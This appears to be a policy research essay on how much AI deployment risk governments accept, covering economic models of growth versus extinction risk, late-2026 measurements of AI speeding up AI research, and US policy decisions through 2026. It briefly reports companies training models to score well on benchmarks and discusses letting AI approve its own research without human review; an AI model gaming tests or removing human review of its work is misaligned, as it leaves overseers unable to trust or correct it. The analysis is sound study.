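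Mayak also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, along which about 28,000 people lived. About 95 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the race to a first bomb does not explain most of the dumping. The country had only a handful of bombs, against about 300 American ones, so the fear of being behind may still have mattered. However, the American plutonium plant at Hanford also discharged waste into a river, which suggests that being behind was not the whole reason.

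The Soviet government could also keep the danger secret from the people it harmed. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to give more weight to a disaster than autocracies do, and they find that a state chooses less safety when it has less to lose from a disaster. Compounding is again not needed to explain the decisions, because a reactor makes about the same amount of plutonium each month regardless of how much the country already has. In 1957, eight years after the first Soviet test, a tank of waste at Mayak exploded after its neglected cooling system failed, forcing more than 10,000 people from their homes.

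## How much risk a government without a rival would accept

A government may take risks with AI because it wants what AI can produce or because it fears falling behind a rival. Considering a government without a rival isolates the first motive and gives a baseline for measuring the second. Economists who have modelled the choice between growth and safety disagree about whether faster growth is a reason to hurry, even without a rival.

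### Trading income against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate $g$ but carries a yearly chance $\delta$ of ending human life. A government should keep using it as long as

$$v(c) \le \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so $v$ is about 6. If the AI brings growth of 10 percent a year at a 1 percent yearly risk, the ratio on the right is 10 and the government uses it. At a 2 percent risk, the ratio is 5 and the government never starts. Jones chose these risks only as illustrations.

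As people get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive, so $v$ rises. The government therefore stops using the AI at some point, as a single firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. When it stops depends on $\gamma$, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. At a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the government then uses the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accepts a total risk of 33 percent. If $\gamma$ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. The government then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.

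Poorer countries would accept more risk. With $\gamma$ at 2, $v$ is only 2.5 for a country with half the American level of consumption. That country would use the AI with the 2 percent yearly risk for about five years, at a total risk of 10 percent, while the United States would not use it at all. Two governments that share a danger can therefore disagree about whether to accept it, even when they are not competing.

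Population size cancels out of Jones's condition because a larger population increases both the total gains and the number of lives at risk. So a government that counts only its own citizens accepts the same risk as one that counts everybody. But foreigners who share the danger and not the growth would risk their lives without benefiting.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's other model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when the government deploys the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk the government would accept for each of three possible rewards.

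| $\gamma$ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite consumption would add little to the value of a year of life. On Jones's scale, where death counts as 0, a year is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, and ordinary growth would deliver much of that improvement anyway. Halving the death rate, by contrast, raises the discounted total of life-years by a third. If growth stayed at 2 percent, longer lives alone would justify a risk of about 26 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for faster growth alone.

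A government with a $\gamma$ of 2 therefore can't justify a 20 percent risk of extinction by higher incomes. If it accepts that risk, it must be counting on longer lives or worrying about a rival.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the accepted risk. In Jones's model, cutting the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points lowers the risk accepted for infinite consumption from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises the accepted risk from 30 to 91 percent. Part of that rise comes from assuming that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

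All these figures treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and they would accept less risk. The models also leave out safety research. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a rational individual would spend heavily on reducing extinction risk and would in some cases prefer that nobody developed transformative AI. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets a government pause to make AI safer. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the results included cases where pausing is best.

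### Adopting a powerful technology slowly

Waiting can also show whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that may later prove harmful. If it does, some sectors can't switch back.

In one example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, to about 8 percent after 20 years. The government should start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and add others as it becomes more confident.

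In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best pace of adoption is slower when the technology improves faster, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. At their discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent harm that starts at 1 unit a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 71 at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one. The benefits grow too, but a government that waits loses only the early ones, since the technology keeps improving in the meantime.

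The result reverses if the harm is smaller than what the technology produces. The technology is then worth using in the long run even after a disaster, and faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. Even with large harms, faster growth can speed up adoption in the early years.

The government in this model is risk-neutral, so its caution comes from irreversibility, whereas in Jones's models caution comes from the falling value of additional consumption. The government also learns about dangers at the same speed no matter how widely the economy uses the technology. If use in a few sectors would reveal dangers sooner, early experiments would make sense.

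Even without a foreign rival, domestic firms adopt AI too early because they ignore part of the harm they do to others. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can change that order, and a well-chosen ban is always better than leaving firms alone.

### How faster growth could lower total risk

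The models of Jones and of Acemoglu and Lensman include only the danger from the new technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from a world that is already dangerous because of technologies such as nuclear weapons. Stopping all progress would leave that danger in place. If the yearly chance of these technologies ending civilisation were 0.1 percent, the cumulative chance would reach 63 percent within 1,000 years and keep rising towards certainty.

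If the world stayed at that level of danger for 100 years before progress made it safe, the total risk would be about 10 percent. If technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the total risk would be about 5 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that danger might eventually fall because richer societies value life more relative to consumption, and so give up more consumption for safety. Danger first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In their main model, civilisation has a chance of lasting only if $\gamma$ is above 1. The same preference that makes Jones's government cautious about AI therefore makes growth protective in this model.

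In one simulation, civilisation has a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself carried a one-time risk of more than about 1 percent of ending civilisation, it would lower the overall chance of survival.

Their argument also requires everything that affects danger to speed up together. Suppose safety measures improve only with time and cut the danger to a quarter whenever $1+t$ doubles, where $t$ is the number of years from now. In one such case, civilisation has a 14 percent chance of surviving if technology grows with the square root of $1+t$, but no chance if it grows with the 1.5th power. The effect could be similar if only AI capability sped up, because laws, institutions and safety research might not keep up.

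Moving faster also doesn't reduce risk if the danger comes from each new advance rather than from the years spent living with it. Reaching a risky experiment sooner doesn't make it safer, but stopping before it would avoid the risk. Even so, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of the paper, conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

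### What delay costs people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that threshold would be 33 percent.

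A government might still do better by waiting. Bostrom calculates that if the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is eight months. If safety work removes half each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If safety work achieves nothing, the government should launch at once. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

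Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of the model's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Better medicine without superintelligence would justify a longer wait. Bostrom thinks a delay of 50 years might make sense if ageing were about to slow by 90 percent anyway.

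Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. With 40 years left on average, these people face a yearly chance of death of about 2.5 percent, so Bostrom's government waits only while a year of safety work improves the odds of success by about that much. A government concerned only with humanity's survival would instead count the chance that something else causes extinction while it waits. That chance is 0.1 percent a year by Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for all technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses an estimate for nuclear war of 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001 percent a year, and assumes that a year's delay would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percent. A 1 percent reduction would justify waiting under either extinction figure, but not under Bostrom's 2.5 percent.

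The risk a government accepts may depend on whose lives it counts. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

### When compounding favours waiting

For a government without a rival, compounding increases the benefits lost to delay, but it also increases the value that a disaster would destroy. An invented example shows when each effect is larger. A country's future without AI is worth 100, and AI would add benefits that start at 1 a year and then grow. The discount rate is 5 percent. A failure destroys both the benefits of AI and the original 100, and a year of testing lowers the chance of failure from 10 to 8 percent.

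| Yearly growth of benefits | Value of AI if it works | Gain from testing | Cost of delay if AI improves during testing | Cost of delay if AI improves only through use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3% | 50 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 4% | 100 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 4.5% | 200 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 9.0 |

If AI keeps improving during the test, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the government loses only one year's benefits. Faster growth strengthens the case for waiting, because there is more to protect. If AI improves only through use, all the benefits arrive a year late, and the loss from delay grows with them. In that case, the government tests first if growth is 3 percent but deploys at once if it is 4 percent.

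Better testing can reverse this. If a year of testing lowered the chance of failure from 10 to 4 percent, the government would wait at every growth rate in the table, even if AI improved only through use. When the gains from AI are much larger than everything else, waiting is the better choice if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the discount rate. Cutting the risk from 10 to 8 percent raises that chance by 2 percent, and cutting it to 4 percent raises it by 7 percent.

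Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a scenario in which a laboratory that develops AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. To keep the risk near 1 percent a month, safety research must halve it almost six times, which takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk, and if it were half as productive as Gan assumes, this would take about 34 months. Gan allows only 30 months for the whole of development, because a rival could overtake a slower leader. A government without a rival could take the 34 months and still keep the risk near 1 percent.

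## Whether gains from AI compound: the evidence to late 2026

A government weighing the benefits of deploying AI sooner against the dangers has to estimate how strongly the gains from AI compound, whether or not it has a rival. For decades this question was mainly theoretical. By late 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators had measured how much AI speeds up AI research, and economists had looked for its effects elsewhere. The research speedup is large in at least one laboratory, but AI's effects are still hard to find in most of the economy.

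### The intelligence explosion and its condition

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Current arguments don't require a machine that capable, because AI that does a growing share of AI research might speed up that research long before it surpasses people at everything.

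In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would speed itself up. Better AI helps researchers find improvements, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Without extra staff or chips, progress accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. The condition is

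$$r\,u\,k > 1,$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and $k$ converts growth in efficiency into points. The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1, which means that effort must double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the pace steady. Studies of past models put $k$ at about 6.5, so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

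Suppose that staff and chips stay fixed, research output is proportional to effort, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With the percentages compounded continuously, the next doublings take this long:

| Extra research effort per point | Effort after efficiency doubles | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 times | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
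| 15.4% | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years and four months. This is the explosion Good had in mind, although some physical limit would stop the growth before then.

Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reported productivity to estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, which puts AI in the first row. They also think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

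A loop this weak can still speed up progress greatly while companies keep adding staff and chips. If $s$ is the product $ruk$, efficiency eventually grows $1/(1-s)$ times as fast as it would from added staff and chips alone. At 9 percent per point, $s$ is about 0.59 and the multiple is 2.4. A loop half as strong as a self-sustaining one ($s = 0.5$) could double a company's pace, but progress would slow again if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

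The 9 percent also leaves out improvements in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models with human experts on this skill and finds that a model's taste closely tracks its general capability. But its tasks run on a single chip and give quick, clear results, whereas frontier research is slower and much larger in scale.

### Measurements inside the laboratories

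Early evidence came from measures of research inputs, such as code, and from surveys asking staff how much AI helped. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In May, METR (2026) had found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to judge AI's effect on their own work.

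Even a real rise in output per researcher might not speed up AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

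METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it now. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress once without making gains compound.

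Two things weaken METR's estimate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, so outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure but not most of the reasons for attributing it to AI.

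If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it has probably sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on both software and training compute. If each accounted for half of earlier progress and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress with the same chips takes nine times as much labour.

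Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. But the estimate is sensitive to the weight given to labour. If labour counted for three quarters of software progress instead of half, tripling that progress would take only 4.3 times as much labour.

OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its AI could carry out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It expected overall progress to rise by less than the amount of code written and the number of experiments run, because research has many possible bottlenecks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They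 succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, including planning research projects, drafting short articles and designing graphics. Its researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

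In November, Epoch repeated the test with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

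These results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. A researcher can save days with an assistant whose work needs correcting, and Epoch's work includes little of the coding at which models are strongest. But the models' failures were in judgement, which a laboratory would also have to automate before AI could run its research alone. Two models with similar index scores also differed by 17 points, which is a reason to be cautious about METR's main estimate, since METR measured progress with a version of the same index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

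### What could slow the loop

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If AI proposes ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, the extra ideas are worth little. Researchers have tried to estimate how far labour can replace experiments, without a clear result.

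AI may also improve only some parts of the process. Suppose a model needs 50 units each of two kinds of computation, and AI cuts one of them by 90%. The total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if AI eliminated that part entirely, the other would still require 50 units, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can also improve the part that holds it back.

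Human review limits speed in the same way. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. If these tasks took a tenth of a project's time and AI made the rest instantaneous, projects would go only ten times as fast. A laboratory could remove the limit by letting AI approve its own work, but people would then lose a chance to catch a dangerous system, which would increase deployment risk.

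*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Money could ease the limit on chips for a time. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But power stations and chip factories take years to build, however much a company can pay.

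### Productivity in the wider economy

The revenue figures show that people are adopting AI quickly, but its effect on productivity is much harder to see. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. That is less than half a percent a year, far below the growth of 10 percent or more that would justify large risks in models where a government has no rival.

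Output statistics miss some of the benefit. A study in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots found that users gain considerably more than the companies earn. Hong, Burnham and Bye add that benchmark scores rise faster than economic output partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and partly because companies sometimes train their models to do well on the tests.

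AI might also speed up its own development more than it speeds up the rest of the economy, such as medicine or construction. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which raise output. The gap could arise because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, whereas a hospital may need years to learn whether a new treatment plan works.

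General-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, normally take a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after firms had redesigned their factories around electricity. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI will never produce large gains, though they are better evidence that a country doesn't get most of those gains in its first year with the technology.

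### Invention or diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that nations rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first or dominating a new industry. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing more widely and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan was strong in electronics and many Americans expected it to overtake their country, but the United States used computers across more of its economy. Ding attributes such differences largely to how well a country trains ordinary engineers and connects them with industry.

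In an invented example, a government is deciding whether to delay deployment by a year for tests. Full use of AI is worth 100 a year, use spreads at a steady pace, and the government counts benefits over 40 years without discounting. If it starts now and takes 30 years to reach full use, it gets 2,500. If it starts a year later, it gets 2,400, so under the rule from the adoption models it should accept a deployment risk of at most 4 percent to avoid the delay. A rival that starts a year late but takes only 20 years to reach full use gets 2,900. The first government would therefore gain far more from better training and faster adoption than from skipping the year of tests.

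Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to learn to install and operate. AI might be different, because a system that can do an engineer's work supplies some of the missing skill. Epoch's results suggest that AI generally could not yet do this in November 2026, but models are improving much faster than electric motors did. The research loop also doesn't need wide diffusion, since it can run inside a few companies. Similarly, a state could gain military power from a few very capable systems even if its factories stayed the same. These replies are strongest for a government that wants AI for security, but a government that mainly wants prosperity has little reason to treat a few months as decisive.

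### What a government could reasonably have believed

Until the mid-2020s, governments could treat the intelligence explosion as a coherent argument with almost no measurements to support it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described experts as divided and the evidence as mixed. Forecasters in a pilot study put the chance of six years of progress being compressed into two within the next few years at 18 percent, even assuming that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects. That probability justified preparing for rapid acceleration but was a weak basis for accepting danger to win a race.

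In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A government with access to the confidential report had good reason to expect faster progress than one that read only the public version.

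METR's November assessment surprised professional forecasters too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, but adds that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in early 2026 followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make a continuing acceleration the better explanation.

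By December 2026, a government could therefore reasonably believe that AI was substantially speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, and that this process might become self-sustaining within a year or two, though the evidence had not established that it would. Evidence for general growth, the kind of compounding that gives nobody a reason to race, was strong in capabilities and company revenue but weak so far in national productivity.

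The evidence that a lead widens by itself was the weakest. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and a company can double its pace without pulling away from competitors that are also speeding up. In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on Epoch's index, with one from Google close behind. The size of the gap between the United States and China is a separate question, and it matters more to a government than the pace at any one company.

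Under the earlier formula, doubling growth from 50 to 100 percent a year raises the accepted risk from 12 to 22 percent if the rival stays three months behind. But if the rival speeds up equally, it closes the same capability gap in six weeks, and the accepted risk stays at 12 percent.

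## What governments have said and decided, 2023 to 2026

If governments accept more deployment risk because they expect AI's returns to compound, those that don't expect a lasting lead should have kept more of their safeguards. A decision to give up a safeguard is good evidence of this only if the government already expected compounding returns and the safeguard would have caused delay. Talk of a race is not enough, because politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons can also talk that way, and a government can want to be first without expecting a lead to help it gain a larger one.

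### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to suspend, revise or rescind any action under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy.

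Trump's order is about keeping a lead, and nothing in it implies that the lead would grow by itself. The reporting duty in Biden's order also caused companies little delay, since they had to tell the government about their tests but did not have to wait for permission. The Trump administration later complained that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", so it was objecting at least partly to rules that might have followed.

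Industry pressure is another possible explanation. Trump had promised the repeal before the election, while technology companies were lobbying hard against AI rules. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen said policymakers who favoured regulation changed their position when he brought up China. If he is right, belief in a race affected policy, even though companies were spreading it for their own reasons. But he may have overrated the argument's effect because he was the one making it.

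Ideology explains part of the order. In its opening paragraph, Trump calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a goal unrelated to speed.

The Biden administration had also wanted to stay well ahead of China. In 2022 its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That October, the government tried to protect its lead by restricting exports of AI chips to China, and a year later it introduced a domestic reporting requirement. Since the two administrations had a similar aim but made opposite decisions about the requirement, that aim alone can't explain its repeal.

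### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) comes closer to a theory of compounding. It predicts that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025) quotes David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, telling reporters that to win "you need to have the biggest ecosystem". If common standards then attract more users and developers, the largest ecosystem keeps growing and its lead widens by itself, though the plan does not state this last step.

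The plan asked federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding it money. It also called for reviewing every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, began under Biden, to check that none would "unduly burden AI innovation". For cautious sectors such as healthcare, it proposed a "try-first" culture, with special zones where companies could deploy and test AI quickly.

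The White House acknowledges AI's risks in the same plan, so doubt that AI is dangerous doesn't explain these choices well. It says that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It also proposes government research on understanding and controlling AI systems, better testing methods, and checks on the national security risks of the most advanced models. The administration kept safety measures that could make AI more useful and cut rules that it thought would slow companies down.

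The White House wanted to protect American AI from theft, but it also encouraged companies to release models that anyone can download and modify, hoping that these would become world standards. A government that expected AI-accelerated research to decide the contest would want to keep its best models secret. The White House's strategy depends on wide adoption over years, so it gives little reason to think that a few months of testing would decide the contest.

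Some of the plan has nothing to do with speed, such as its instruction to the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The search for rules to repeal also followed an earlier order on deregulation across the economy, so AI rules were one target among many.

Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That argument would apply even if China had no AI programme. But Arbel and Tokson also quote his fear that an American pause for safety could leave people "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This is one of the clearest official statements that a short delay could cause a permanent loss.

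Fear of falling behind China did not always decide policy. In 2025, lobbyists cited the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that losing ground to China in AI would make the United States "fall behind everywhere". But in July 2025 he joined a 99 to 1 Senate vote to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December, Trump tried again to limit state AI rules, this time by executive order.

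### The economists' report

In a January 2026 report on AI and divergence between countries, White House economists estimated that deregulation would add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, making the American economy 6 to 17 percent larger by 2045. The estimate covers deregulation in general, not just of AI, and leaves out any resulting loss of safety.

The report is weak evidence that expected compounding led to risk-taking. It appeared a year after the repeal, so it can't have caused the repeal. The economists also exclude artificial general intelligence from most of their analysis, although they cite a 2001 estimate that AI able to do all human work could bring growth of 45 percent a year. Their forecasts for more limited AI range from about 1 percent of extra output over ten years to 45 percent.

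Their comparison of countries doesn't show a compounding lead either. In 2024, private AI investment in the United States was about 12 times as large as in China. But seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the one furthest behind trailed the United States by only 11 months.

### The Defense Department's strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy contains the sentence that Arbel and Tokson quote, in which Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

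Arbel and Tokson add in brackets that "alignment" means alignment between humans and AI, but Hegseth does not define the word. It can also mean agreement among offices, and the sentence before it is about how quickly the department learns and adopts AI, so he may have meant that the department should not wait for everyone to agree. The technical meaning seems more likely in an AI strategy, but both readings are possible.

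On either reading, the department accepts more deployment risk in the rest of the strategy. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. The department must also be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said that barriers such as testing and evaluation now count as "operational risks".

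Hegseth's document shows the closest match between belief and decision in the American record. In it, he expects a long race decided by the speed of learning and adoption, and wants even failed projects to speed up learning. This resembles the learning-curve models, in which experience from early use makes later progress easier. The document also weakens a safeguard that takes time.

Hegseth gives no figures, but the earlier formula gives an estimate of the risk his reasoning could justify. Suppose capability grows by 50 percent a year, and a month of testing would put the United States a month behind a rival it would otherwise match. Skipping the test would then be worth a risk of about 4 percent, or 8 percent if capability grows by 100 percent a year. The acceptable risk would be lower for a military system whose failure could kill the wrong people or start a war.

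The department had other reasons to hurry. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, thought the department had long used too little AI and would be more efficient if it used more. Many of the "blockers" concern hiring, contracts and data sharing, where faster decisions may add little danger. Impatience with bureaucracy explains those changes well, but it explains the treatment of testing less well, because testing exists to find dangerous faults.

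Some critics of the strategy doubt that speed would bring the expected reward. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a discussion in which participants pointed out that American strategy assumes technological leadership automatically becomes a military advantage.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also gave the department 180 days to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not impose their own limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

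Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

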